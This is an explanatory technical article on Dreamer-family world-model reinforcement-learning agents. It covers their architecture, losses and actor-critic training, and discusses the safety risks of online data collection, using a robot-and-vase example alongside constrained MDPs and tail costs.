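# Dreamer-type world-model agents and the safety of collecting data in the real environment

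## Learning by trial and error, with and without a model

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A Dreamer agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what follows from an action, and then practises on trajectories that the network generates. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first generation, DreamerV1, which was followed by DreamerV2 (2020), DreamerV3 (2023) and Dreamer 4 (2025). Although the practice is simulated, most of these agents gather the data for the world model by acting in their real environment while they are only partly trained. Their mistakes do no harm in a video game, but a physical machine that learns the same way can break things or hurt people.

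### A robot, a goal and a vase

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a numerical score. For example, a small wheeled robot in a room might have to reach a mark on the floor without a programmed route. A vase stands between the robot and the mark. Each time the robot reaches the mark, it earns a point and the mark moves to a new spot.

Time is divided into steps. At each step the room has a *state*, which consists of the positions and speeds of the robot, the mark and the vase, and anything else that affects what happens next. The robot usually has no direct access to the state. It receives an *observation*, such as a camera image in which a chair may hide the vase. It then takes an *action*, a command to its wheels, and the room moves to a new state. The robot receives a *reward* with the next observation. Here the reward is 1 when the robot arrives at the mark and 0 otherwise.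 The *policy* is the rule that determines the robot's next action from what it has observed. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights. An *episode* is one run from start to reset.

This set-up is formally called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. When the agent receives only observations rather than the state itself, the process is partially observable. Hafner and colleagues formulate their tasks this way.

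The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.98, a point 20 steps away has a weight of about 0.67, and a point 30 steps away about 0.55. The reward doesn't depend on what happens to the vase, so if the direct way to the mark brushes past the vase and the detour takes ten steps longer, the direct way has the higher return.

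At first, the robot must try actions to learn which ones lead to reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a factory arm that moves at random early in training and could hit the people working next to it.

### Three ways to use experience

A *model-free* agent adjusts its policy directly from real steps and never learns to predict the room. This works but takes a great many steps. Hafner and colleagues compared agents on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input. D4PG, the best model-free agent in the comparison, reached an average score of 786 after 100 million environment steps. DreamerV1 reached 823 after 5 million. Every real step is a chance to hit the vase, so this twentyfold reduction matters for safety as well as speed, though five million steps still leave many chances for a collision.

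An agent with a world model can use it in two quite different ways, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, call planning with a model and learning from imagination. A planning agent consults the model at the moment of decision: it compares candidate action sequences by their predicted results, and acts on the best. Three well-known systems do this:

- PlaNet plans in a compact learned representation of camera images.
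- MuZero runs a tree search over a model that predicts rewards and values and never reconstructs the image.
- TD-MPC2 plans a short way ahead, adds an estimate of the value beyond that point, and covers many continuous-control tasks.

PlaNet, also by Hafner's group, averaged 332 on the 20 tasks after the same 5 million steps as DreamerV1.

In learning from imagination, the model generates experience and the policy learns from it during training. At run time, the policy chooses actions without using the model. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy can still keep the biases of the imagined experience.

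The idea goes back to Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton applied the same update to real and hypothetical steps. The system picks a state, chooses an action, and gets the next state and the reward from either the world or its model. It then corrects its estimate of how good the state was and makes the action more or less likely in future. Real steps also update the model.

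Sutton tried this on a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a single reward at the goal. With no hypothetical steps, the system learned only the last move before the goal on its first trip, and about one more move on each further trip. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. These problems were small enough for lookup tables. A companion paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, already notes that learned models are often incorrect.

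In one variant of Dyna, Sutton added a bonus for actions that the system had not tried for a long time. Only the system with the bonus discovered a shortcut that opened late in the experiment. The bonus encourages the system to try actions because their consequences are uncertain. In a maze, this wastes a few moves, but the same bonus would encourage a robot that had not pushed the vase for a long time to push it, which could break it.

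Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied the approach to images. One network compresses each image into a short code, a second predicts the next code from the current one and the action, and a very small controller picks the actions. For a task in the video game Doom, where the player must dodge fireballs, they recorded 10,000 runs of a random policy, fitted the two networks to the recordings, and trained the controller entirely inside the predicted game. In the real game, the controller survived for about 1,100 steps on average, above the 750 required to solve the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the design to work Schmidhuber published in 1990, and describes Dreamer as the line of work that combined the image and prediction networks into one jointly trained model.

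Papers in this literature use "trajectory" and "rollout" inconsistently. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, reserves "trajectory" for a sequence from the real environment and "rollout" for one generated by a model, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber use "rollout" for both. Calling a model-generated sequence an "imagined rollout" avoids the ambiguity.

### Where the data comes from

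*Online interaction* means the agent acts in the real environment during training and learns from what happens. In *offline learning*, the agent has only a fixed dataset recorded earlier, and it does not act until training is over.

Dreamer agents store their past real experience in a *replay buffer* and sample from it repeatedly to train the world model, so the experience of breaking one vase can inform thousands of updates. In the usual Dreamer set-up, the agent's own actions keep adding to the buffer, so learning from a buffer does not in itself make an agent offline.

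Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned without playing the game itself, but only after a random policy had played it 10,000 times to collect data. In a real room, a random policy might break a vase. Ha and Schmidhuber also explained that one round of data collection is not enough for harder problems, because an agent can reach some parts of its world only after it has learned how to get there. A robot that moves at random near its starting point records nothing about the far side of the room, so a model trained on those recordings has little basis for predicting what happens there. This is the main reason to return to the real environment with a partly trained policy.

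### Why the vase needs its own signal

Subtracting p points from the reward for every collision protects the vase only if p is large enough. Suppose that each trip earns one point, and that a competent robot makes 10 trips per episode and hits the vase twice on the direct route, but makes 6 trips with no hits on the detour. The direct route then scores 10 − 2p and the detour 6, so the robot learns the detour only if p is above 2. The designer has to choose p before training, when nobody knows how many trips or collisions each route will produce. If someone later doubles the points per trip, p has to be above 4, even though the vase is no more fragile.

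Setting p very high to be safe can teach the robot to stand still, so that it never finds the detour. Early in training, the robot may complete one trip and collide three times, for a score of 1 − 3p. If p is more than one third, that score is negative, and the robot would do better by standing still, which scores 0.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei make this argument more generally. A designer cannot work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too severe, the agent may not learn at all. They propose tracking safety with a separate signal, the *cost*, instead of including it in the reward. Their benchmark includes "vases", small blocks that represent fragile objects. By default, the cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe and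 0 otherwise.

With a cost in hand, the task becomes a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP):

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, the sums run over an episode, E is the average over episodes, and d is the *cost limit*. The designer now specifies an outcome, such as at most half a collision per episode, which means the same however much reward a trip earns. The training algorithm has to find the trade-off between reward and cost. In OpenAI's example of a self-driving car, ordinary reinforcement learning fixes the penalty for a collision in advance, while the constrained version fixes an acceptable collision rate and raises the penalty until the car meets it.

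Somebody still has to write the cost function, and one that penalizes only broken vases won't stop the agent from hurting the cat. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want. They answer that a cost function can be learned from human feedback, just as a reward can, and they conjecture that a rule such as not striking a person should carry over from one task to the next.

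A more technical weakness is that the constraint limits only the average cost, because E is an expectation. In the invented example with d = 0.5, the robot does better by taking the direct way in one episode out of four than by always taking the detour. It then averages 7 trips instead of 6, and the constraint still holds because two collisions in every fourth episode average exactly 0.5. This is probably fine if the cost stands for scuff marks, but hardly anyone would accept it if the cost stands for injuries. *SteinGate* (2026) objects to the average because many safe runs can offset a rare catastrophe, and proposes a tail-sensitive alternative.

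Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a starker example. A policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10 has a mean cost of 10, which is under a limit of 25. They tested five standard constrained algorithms, all model-free, on simulated navigation tasks and found that the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of those policies also exceeded the limit on the mean, so much of the excess comes from failing to satisfy the constraint. The clearest case of a policy that met the limit but still had very high costs in its worst episodes came from Constrained Policy Optimization on one of the tasks, with a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139. That policy also performed the task poorly, with a return of 2.9, while three of the others reached about 25. Ray and colleagues list versions of the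 constraint that limit cost in the worst episodes or in each state separately, but designers usually limit the mean.

The CMDP also defines which policies are acceptable, but not how the agent should behave while learning one. *Safe exploration* is the stricter requirement that the agent respect the limit during learning too. Ray and colleagues measure it by dividing the total cost of a training run by the number of steps. In their tests over 18 environments, one constrained algorithm finished with under 3 per cent of the excess cost of its unconstrained counterpart, but its cost rate over all of training was still about a quarter of the counterpart's. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the cost rate includes cost that the limit allows. Even so, an agent can incur substantial cost during training before it learns a policy with little excess cost.

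### The training loop

Ha and Schmidhuber sketched a repeating procedure for harder tasks, and DreamerV1 runs one of this kind:

1. Collect: the agent acts in the real environment with its current policy and stores the episode in the replay buffer. **This is the only step that touches the real world.**
2. Fit the model: the world model trains on sequences from the buffer.
3. Train in imagination: starting from situations in the buffer, the model and the policy generate imagined rollouts, and the policy improves on them.
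4. Collect again, with the improved policy.

DreamerV1 has no trained policy in the first round, so it fills the buffer with a few episodes of random actions. In later rounds it adds noise to the policy's actions so that it collects experience the buffer doesn't already contain.

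## How the world model is built and trained

In the second step of the training loop, the agent fits its world model to sequences from the replay buffer. From DreamerV1 to DreamerV3, this model is a *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM), which *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced for the planning agent PlaNet. An RSSM condenses what the agent observes into a *latent state*, a compact internal code for the situation, and predicts how that state changes from step to step. Because it can do so without producing images, prediction takes little compute. The DreamerV2 paper, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), reports running 2,500 imagined rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor.

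### The six networks

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on DreamerV3, describes a world model made of six networks that train together. The latent state at step t has two parts, hₜ and zₜ. The observation is xₜ, the action is aₜ, and a hat marks a prediction.

| Network | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁ | hₜ |
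| Encoder | hₜ, xₜ | zₜ |
| Dynamics predictor | hₜ | ẑₜ, a prediction of zₜ |
| Reward predictor | hₜ, zₜ | r̂ₜ, the predicted reward |
| Continue predictor | hₜ, zₜ | n̂ₜ, whether the episode goes on |
| Decoder | hₜ, zₜ | x̂ₜ, a reconstruction of the observation |

The sequence model is a gated recurrent unit, a network that at each step keeps part of its previous contents and overwrites the rest. In the default model of 200 million parameters, h is a list of 8,192 numbers (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the preprint of the same work). Only the sequence model takes the action as an input, so an action can affect the model's predictions of the future only through h.

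The encoder takes the observation and outputs probabilities, and the model samples z from them. In DreamerV2, z consists of 32 variables that each take one of 32 values, so it represents a grey image of 4,096 pixels in at most 160 bits. DreamerV3 uses the same kind of z, with 16 to 96 possible values per variable depending on model size.

The dynamics predictor outputs probabilities for the same variables from h, without the image. It treats the variables as independent given h, which makes sampling fast.

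The other three networks use both parts of the state. The continue predictor lets imagined rollouts account for episodes that would have ended, for instance because the player died. The decoder mainly provides a training signal, but it also lets people see what the model predicts. Given five frames of an unseen video and the full list of actions, DreamerV3 predicted the next 45 frames, both for a walk through a maze and for a four-legged robot.

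### Why the state has two parts

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), *h* is for memory and *z* is for uncertainty. If the robot drives past the vase and the camera can no longer see it, the sequence model can carry the vase's position forward in *h* unchanged. A model with only a random part would have to preserve the position through a new random draw at every step. The PlaNet paper (Hafner et al.) notes that such a model could in theory learn to switch off the randomness for some components, but that training may not find this solution.

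A model with only a deterministic part can give only one prediction, even when several outcomes are possible. If a cat in a doorway may run left or right, the best single prediction under a squared-error loss is the average, which puts the cat in the middle and matches neither outcome. With the stochastic part z, the model can sample "left" in one rollout and "right" in another. The PlaNet paper adds that a purely deterministic model makes it easy for a planner to exploit the model's inaccuracies.

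Hafner and colleagues tested both reduced versions on six simulated control tasks with camera images. Both parts mattered on all six, and without the random part the agent did not learn at all. The researchers tentatively suggest two reasons. The tasks may look random to an agent that cannot observe the whole starting state, or the noise may add a safety margin by favouring action sequences that still work when things go slightly differently.

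The memory, h, has a fixed size and must hold all the information the agent keeps about the episode. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, argue that cues about hidden conditions such as friction or gravity can therefore get lost in h or register late. With such a delay, a robot on a wet floor would misjudge its braking distance until enough steps had passed. The team gave DreamerV3 a separate encoder that infers hidden conditions from a short window of recent steps, and they report gains of up to 96.4 per cent over agents with no information about the conditions.

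### One step with an image and one without

Suppose the robot is a metre from the vase and has just turned its wheels to the left. With a real camera image, the step goes as follows:

1. The sequence model combines the previous state with the command to the wheels and outputs hₜ.
2. The encoder takes hₜ and the new image, and the model draws zₜ from the resulting probabilities. If the wheels slipped, the image shows the vase closer than it should be, and zₜ can record this.
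3. The reward predictor, the continue predictor and the decoder compute their outputs from hₜ and zₜ. During training, the losses compare these outputs with what the buffer recorded.
4. Also during training, the dynamics predictor computes its own probabilities for zₜ from hₜ, for comparison with the encoder's.

In imagination, the sequence model computes hₜ in the same way, but there is no image to encode. The model instead draws ẑₜ from the dynamics predictor's probabilities and uses it in place of zₜ. The reward and continue predictors compute their outputs from hₜ and ẑₜ, and the actor chooses the next action from the same state. The decoder is not needed. The next step starts from hₜ and ẑₜ.

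Röder and colleagues call the two modes posterior inference and prior prediction. The agent uses posterior inference when it acts in the real environment, so each new image can correct a wrong prediction. It uses prior prediction in imagination, where there are no new images to correct an error and every later step builds on it.

### The three losses

Training adjusts all six networks to reduce one sum, added up over the steps of each sequence:

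L = 1 · L_pred + 1 · L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

The three terms are the prediction loss, the dynamics loss and the representation loss:

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(nₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])

The prediction loss is small when the model gave high probability to the observation, the reward and the continue flag. In the other two losses, q stands for the encoder's probabilities and p for the dynamics predictor's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q and is zero when they agree. It is measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The *stop-gradient* sg(·) makes training treat its argument as a constant.

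The dynamics loss L_dyn and the representation loss L_rep therefore always have the same value, and differ only in which parts of the model they update. The dynamics loss trains the dynamics predictor, and the sequence model that feeds it, to match the encoder's codes. The representation loss, which has a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict.

Without the prediction loss, the encoder could output the same code for every image. The dynamics predictor would then always be right, but the code would contain no information about the image. Without the dynamics loss, the dynamics predictor would not be trained, and imagined rollouts would be sequences of arbitrary codes. Without the representation loss, nothing would discourage the encoder from filling z with unpredictable details, such as the flicker of a lamp. The dynamics predictor would still have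 to predict them, one independent variable at a time.

The stop-gradients let the two pulls have different strengths. A single divergence term can shrink either because the prediction improves or because the code becomes less informative. Hafner and colleagues wanted to avoid pulling the codes towards the poor predictions made early in training, so DreamerV2 uses *KL balancing*, which weights the pull on the predictor more heavily. On 55 Atari games, KL balancing raised the score on 44, lowered it on 6 and made little difference on 5.

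The floor of one nat, known as *free bits*, addresses the same problem when the divergence is already small. At that point, the easiest way to reduce it further may be to remove information from the code. Below one nat, max(1, KL) equals 1, so both KL losses have zero gradient and only the prediction loss still trains the networks.

The floor leaves some prediction errors uncorrected. Suppose one variable in z records whether the vase has fallen, the encoder assigns a probability close to 1 that it has, based on the image, and the dynamics predictor had given this a probability p. The divergence is then about −ln p, which is 2.3 nats for p = 10 per cent and 1 nat, the floor, for p = 37 per cent. If the model predicted everything else in the code perfectly, this step would not train it to raise p above 37 per cent. This is a limiting case that follows from the formula. When errors elsewhere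 in the code lift the total divergence above the floor, the step does train the model to raise p further.

Before DreamerV3, the weight on the divergence had to suit the task. Complex scenes contain a lot of irrelevant detail, so they require a high weight to keep the codes simple. In a plain game where single pixels matter, a high weight would erase those pixels from the codes. DreamerV2 used 0.1 for Atari and 1.0 for continuous control. Hafner and colleagues found that combining the floor with a small representation loss let them use the same settings for every task. They also removed several techniques one at a time on a set of 14 tasks and found that KL balancing with free bits mattered most. Each technique was critical on some tasks but could make no difference on others.

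If the dynamics predictor assigned zero probability to a value that then occurred, the divergence would be infinite. DreamerV3 therefore mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into the outputs of the encoder and the dynamics predictor, which also prevents the sudden spikes in the loss seen in the group's earlier experiments.

### Predicting large and small numbers

A reward may be 0.01 in one task and 1,000 in another. Squared error on a target of 1,000 can make training diverge, so DreamerV3 compresses large numbers first:

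symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

The symlog function turns 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9, and leaves 0.01 almost unchanged. The network predicts the compressed value, and the inverse function, symexp, restores the original scale. DreamerV3 applies symlog to sensor readings, both as inputs and as targets for the decoder.

Rewards and the critic's values can be noisy, so the agent predicts them using *two-hot* prediction. The network outputs probabilities over fixed bins, spaced more widely the farther they are from zero, and the prediction is the probability-weighted average of the bins. Training splits the target between the two nearest bins. For example, a reward of 2.5 between bins at 2 and 4 becomes 0.75 on the lower bin and 0.25 on the upper. The size of the update then depends on the probabilities, not on the size of the reward. The output weights start at zero so that an untrained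 network predicts zero reward instead of a large random one.

The model predicts the average reward, so a 99 per cent chance of +2 and a 1 per cent chance of −100 give a prediction of 0.98. A rare disaster therefore looks like a slightly worse ordinary outcome, much as it does under a limit on average cost.

### From PlaNet to DreamerV3 and beyond

The division into h and z has stayed the same since PlaNet, but the form of z has changed, and so has the way training matches the dynamics predictor to the encoder.

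| Agent | Random part z | Matching predictor and encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | 30 Gaussian variables | One divergence term with 3 free nats |
| DreamerV1 | Gaussian variables | One divergence term with free nats |
| DreamerV2 | 32 categorical variables with 32 values each | KL balancing (0.8 to 0.2), no free nats, weight set by type of task |
| DreamerV3 | Categorical variables with 1 per cent uniform mixture | Separate losses (1 and 0.1), one free nat, fixed weights |

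DreamerV1 kept PlaNet's world model and replaced the planner with a policy that learns in imagination. DreamerV2 replaced the model's Gaussian variables with categorical ones, which did better on 42 of the 55 Atari games and worse on 8. Hafner and colleagues say that they do not know why. One of their four hypotheses is that a Gaussian variable has a single peak, so it fits badly when the next image could be one of several quite different ones, while categorical variables can put weight on several values at once. Drawing a category has no gradient, so DreamerV2 uses a *straight-through* estimate, which passes the gradient of the probabilities back as if no draw had taken place. DreamerV3 added the robustness techniques, a larger replay buffer, a new optimizer, and a sequence model whose recurrent weights are split into eight blocks, so that the memory can grow without a quadratic increase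 in computation.

Later world models often replace the recurrent core with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. It computes each prediction directly from a window of earlier steps, so the past does not have to fit into a single recurrent state h. Transformer-based agents do not necessarily play better. On 26 Atari games with about two hours of experience each, DreamerV3 reached a mean of 125 per cent of a human gamer's score, while the transformer-based agents IRIS and TWM reached 105 and 96, though TWM had a slightly higher median than DreamerV3. Diffusion models generate the next observation by starting from random noise and removing it in several passes, which can render fine detail but takes more computation per step. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report that Dreamer 4, which uses a transformer, simulates complex object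 interactions in real time.

### What the latent state learns from

The reward signal contributes little to the latent state. Hafner and colleagues trained two restricted versions of DreamerV3 on the 14 tasks. The first prevented errors in reconstructing the observation from changing the latent state, and the second did the same for errors in predicting rewards and values. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction, while the reward and value signals improved it further on some of the tasks.

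The DreamerV2 paper reports a similar experiment, with scores measured as a fraction of the human world record on each game, capped at 1 and averaged over the 55 games. The full agent scored 0.25, compared with 0.24 without the reward signal and 0.01 without the image signal.

These experiments show that the model needs a rich signal from its observations, but two papers from 2026 suggest that the signal doesn't have to be pixel reconstruction. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) removes the decoder from DreamerV3 and instead trains the latent state to match a compressed version of the image, feature by feature, while penalizing features that duplicate one another. The resulting agent was competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, and a training run took 4.4 hours instead of 7.0. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) also trains without reconstruction and reports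 matching the original Dreamer on the survival game Crafter.

The choice of signal matters most for small objects. A reconstruction loss is computed over pixels, so a wall affects it far more than a distant vase. DreamerV2 did clearly worse than model-free agents on only one game, Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel. Morihira and colleagues built five tasks to test this problem, for example by shrinking a ball to a twelfth of its size and a pole to a twentieth of its width. Their agent beat DreamerV3 on these tasks by a wide margin. This matters for safety because a small hazard may not be represented in the latent state at all.

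### A reward predictor but no cost predictor

None of the six networks predicts a safety cost. If the robot breaks the vase in an imagined rollout, the latent state may well represent the pieces, and the decoder could reconstruct an image of them, but the actor and the critic receive no cost value for the damage. In the standard model, harm can influence behaviour only through the reward or the continue flag.

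DreamerV3's best-known task, collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft, both penalizes lost health and ends the episode at death. The agent earns 1 point for each of twelve milestones and loses 0.01 for each heart of health lost. Hafner and colleagues did not investigate whether this penalty helps. One milestone offsets a hundred lost hearts, and a separate cost is meant to avoid this kind of fixed exchange rate between reward and harm. Because death ends the episode, the continue predictor can learn to anticipate it, and a rollout that leads to death forgoes all later reward. This does not work for harms that leave the episode running, such as a broken vase.

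Safe variants of Dreamer add a seventh network that predicts cost from h and z. This network has to learn from recorded costs, and when the agent collects data online, it gets examples of unsafe events by causing them.

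## How behaviour is learned from imagined rollouts

Once it has a trained world model, a Dreamer agent can learn behaviour from imagined rollouts, without acting in the real environment. This learning uses two more networks, an actor and a critic. The *actor* is the policy. It takes the latent state sₜ (made up of hₜ and zₜ) and outputs probabilities for the possible actions. The *critic* takes the same state and predicts the return that the current actor will collect from that state onward. The actor does not use the model's predictions when it acts in the real environment, so any caution in its behaviour there must come from this training.

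### One update

DreamerV3 repeats these steps throughout training:

1. The agent draws 16 recorded sequences of 64 steps from the replay buffer and encodes them. This gives 1,024 latent states, each of which starts one imagined rollout.
2. From each start, the actor samples an action and the world model predicts the next latent state. They do this 15 times, which yields about 15,000 imagined steps.
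3. The reward predictor, the continue predictor and the critic evaluate the states along the way.
4. Working backwards from the last state, the agent combines these predictions into a *lambda-return* for each state, an estimate of the reward still to come.
5. The critic trains to predict the lambda-returns.
6. The actor trains to make an action more likely if its lambda-return was higher than the critic had predicted, and less likely if it was lower.

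In DreamerV1 and DreamerV2, the world model stays fixed during the last two steps, so the actor can't raise its score by altering the model's predictions. It can still drift towards situations where those predictions are wrong.

A robot can rehearse many approaches to the vase from a spot where it once stood, but an imagined rollout of 15 steps doesn't take it far from where it has been. Even so, the agent reuses its real data heavily. Hafner and colleagues count 468 billion imagined states and 50 million real inputs in one DreamerV2 run, a ratio of more than 9,000 to one.

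### Lambda-returns

There are two obvious ways to estimate how good an imagined state is. The agent can add up the predicted rewards until the rollout stops, which ignores everything later. Or it can take one predicted reward and let the critic estimate the rest, which works badly while the critic is poor. The lambda-return blends the two:

Vₜ = rₜ + γ((1 − λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λ Vₜ₊₁)

Here v(sₜ₊₁) is the critic's value for the next state, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At the last state of the rollout, V is simply the critic's value. With λ = 0 the estimate uses one reward and then the critic. With λ = 1 it uses every predicted reward in the rollout and consults the critic only at the end. (The DreamerV3 papers print vₜ in place of v(sₜ₊₁), but the DreamerV2 paper and the restatement of DreamerV3 by Morihira and colleagues both have the value of the next state.)

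For a small example, let γ = λ = 0.9 and let the rollout have three states. The robot earns nothing at step 1 and reaches the mark at step 2, so r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1. The critic gives the second state a value of 0.5 and the third a value of 2. Working backwards:

V₃ = 2

V₂ = 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2) = 2.8

V₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.8) = 2.313

The critic's value for the second state was far too low, since that state leads straight to a reward, but this error hardly affects V₁. The one-step estimate uses that value and equals 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The two-step estimate uses the reward at the mark and the critic's value after it, and equals 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52. The lambda-return weights these estimates by 0.1 and 0.9, which again gives 2.313.

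Dreamer, DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 all use λ = 0.95. In a 15-step rollout, the longest estimate therefore gets about 49 per cent of the weight for the first state, and the shorter estimates get the rest.

### What an early end costs

The full formula also multiplies everything after rₜ by the continue flag nₜ, which drops from 1 to 0 when the episode ends:

Vₜ = rₜ + γ nₜ((1 − λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λ Vₜ₊₁)

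Suppose the robot falls down a staircase just after reaching the mark, and the episode ends after step 2. Then V₂ = 1, and V₁ = 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.855. The fall lowers V₁ from 2.313 to 0.855, and the whole difference is reward the robot would otherwise have collected.

How much a fall lowers V₂ thus depends on the value the critic predicts for what would have followed. If the value of the third state were 0.1 instead of 2, V₂ would be 1.09 without the fall and 1 with it, a difference of only 0.09. If it were −2, because the designer had added penalties and the critic predicted many of them, V₂ would be −0.8 without the fall and 1 with it, so the actor would learn to fall.

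Using the flag is still much better than leaving it out. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) describes *Dream Rehearsal*, a method in which the actor imitates selected imagined rollouts so that it does not forget old tasks. In tasks with episodes of about ten steps, 99.7 per cent of the 15-step rollouts passed the end of the episode, and a naive score kept adding up rewards and values in latent states beyond it, on which the model had never trained. Weighting by survival caused a different error on long tasks. A rollout that reached the goal ended there and lost its later value, while one that wandered kept the critic's optimistic estimate, so the ranking was almost exactly reversed. The remedy was to rank any rollout that had earned a reward in imagination above all those with only a high estimated value. Dreamer's own update does not choose rollouts to imitate, but an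 overoptimistic critic also biases that update towards wandering.

### Training the critic

The critic's two-hot output is a probability distribution over returns, and its loss is small when it gave high probability to the lambda-return:

L_critic = −Σₜ ln p(Vₜ | sₜ)

The critic's distribution can represent a state from which the return is either 0 or 10. However, the agent uses only the average of that distribution to compute lambda-returns and update the actor. The critic's output may include a one-in-a-hundred chance of a terrible outcome, but that chance affects the actor only through the average.

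The critic's targets include its own predictions, so its errors can compound. To slow this, Hafner and colleagues add a loss term that pulls the critic towards the predictions of a copy whose weights are a running average of the critic's past weights. Because some rewards are hard to predict, they also train the critic on recorded sequences from the replay buffer, with a loss weight of 0.3, so that it learns partly from rewards that really occurred. The actor trains only on imagined rollouts.

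### Training the actor

DreamerV3 updates the actor with *Reinforce*, an estimator from 1992. It samples actions, observes how well they turned out, and raises or lowers their probabilities accordingly:

L_actor = −Σₜ [ sg((Vₜ − v(sₜ)) / max(1, S)) · ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + η H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

The *advantage*, Vₜ − v(sₜ), is how much better things went than the critic had predicted. If the critic's value for the first state in the example is 2, the advantage without the fall is 0.313, and training makes the action more likely. With the fall, the advantage is −1.145, and training makes the action less likely. Without the subtraction, both actions would have positive scores, so each would become more likely whenever the actor tried it. The subtraction removes much of the noise in the update without changing its average.

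H is the *entropy* of the actor's probabilities, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy bonus rewards the actor for staying random. Its weight η is 0.0003, so with 25 possible actions it adds at most about 0.001 per step. This is negligible next to an advantage of 0.3, but it can outweigh the advantages when they are all close to zero, as they are before the agent has found any reward.

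A fixed weight can only work if returns have a similar size in every task. This is the purpose of S, which measures the spread of the lambda-returns in a batch:

S = running average of (95th percentile of V − 5th percentile of V)

If the returns mostly lie between 100 and 600, S is 500, and an advantage of 50 becomes 0.1. Using percentiles keeps a few outlier episodes from inflating S. The percentiles only set the divisor and don't clip anything, so a rare and very bad return still gives a large negative advantage.

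The max(1, S) in the formula matters when rewards are rare. If all returns in a batch lie within 0.02 of each other, dividing by the spread would enlarge them fiftyfold, and most of the enlarged differences would be prediction error. DreamerV3 leaves such small returns unchanged, and the entropy bonus keeps the actor trying different actions. Hafner and colleagues report that normalizing the advantages instead, or dividing by the standard deviation, does amplify this error. In their tests, return scaling was the most important robustness technique after those for the world model.

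The actor also keeps some randomness that training cannot remove. When actions are discrete, its probabilities include the same 1 per cent uniform mixture as the world model's. A Minecraft episode can last 36,000 steps and there are 25 actions, so the agent takes each action at least 14 times on average in a full-length episode, even if the actor has learned that the action is bad. A robot with a discrete full-speed action would likewise take it occasionally.

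Dreamer 4 keeps the lambda-returns and the critic, but, as Hafner and colleagues explain, its actor loss uses only the sign of the advantage, so it needs no scaling. However, the size of a disaster no longer affects the update. For example, a hypothetical action might have an advantage of 0.1 in 99 rollouts and −100 in one. Reinforce would strongly lower the action's probability. If positive and negative cases are equally common in the rest of the batch, the sign-based loss would raise it, because 99 equally weighted rollouts favour the action and only one counts against it.

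### Gradients through the dynamics

DreamerV1 trained its actor quite differently. The predicted return depends on the imagined states, which depend on the actions, which depend on the actor's weights. All the links are neural networks, so the agent can calculate how the return would change if the actor had steered slightly further to the left. Hafner and colleagues made the random choice of action part of this chain by writing it as

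a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s) · ε)

where the actor outputs μ and σ, and ε is noise drawn separately. The actor's update simply follows the gradient of the lambda-returns through all 15 steps.

Reinforce gives one number per action, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted, and it needs many rollouts to average out luck. The gradient through the dynamics also gives the direction in which to change each action. However, it relies on the learned model's gradients, which may be wrong even where the model's predictions are good. Discrete latent variables have no true gradients, so the method uses the straight-through approximation instead.

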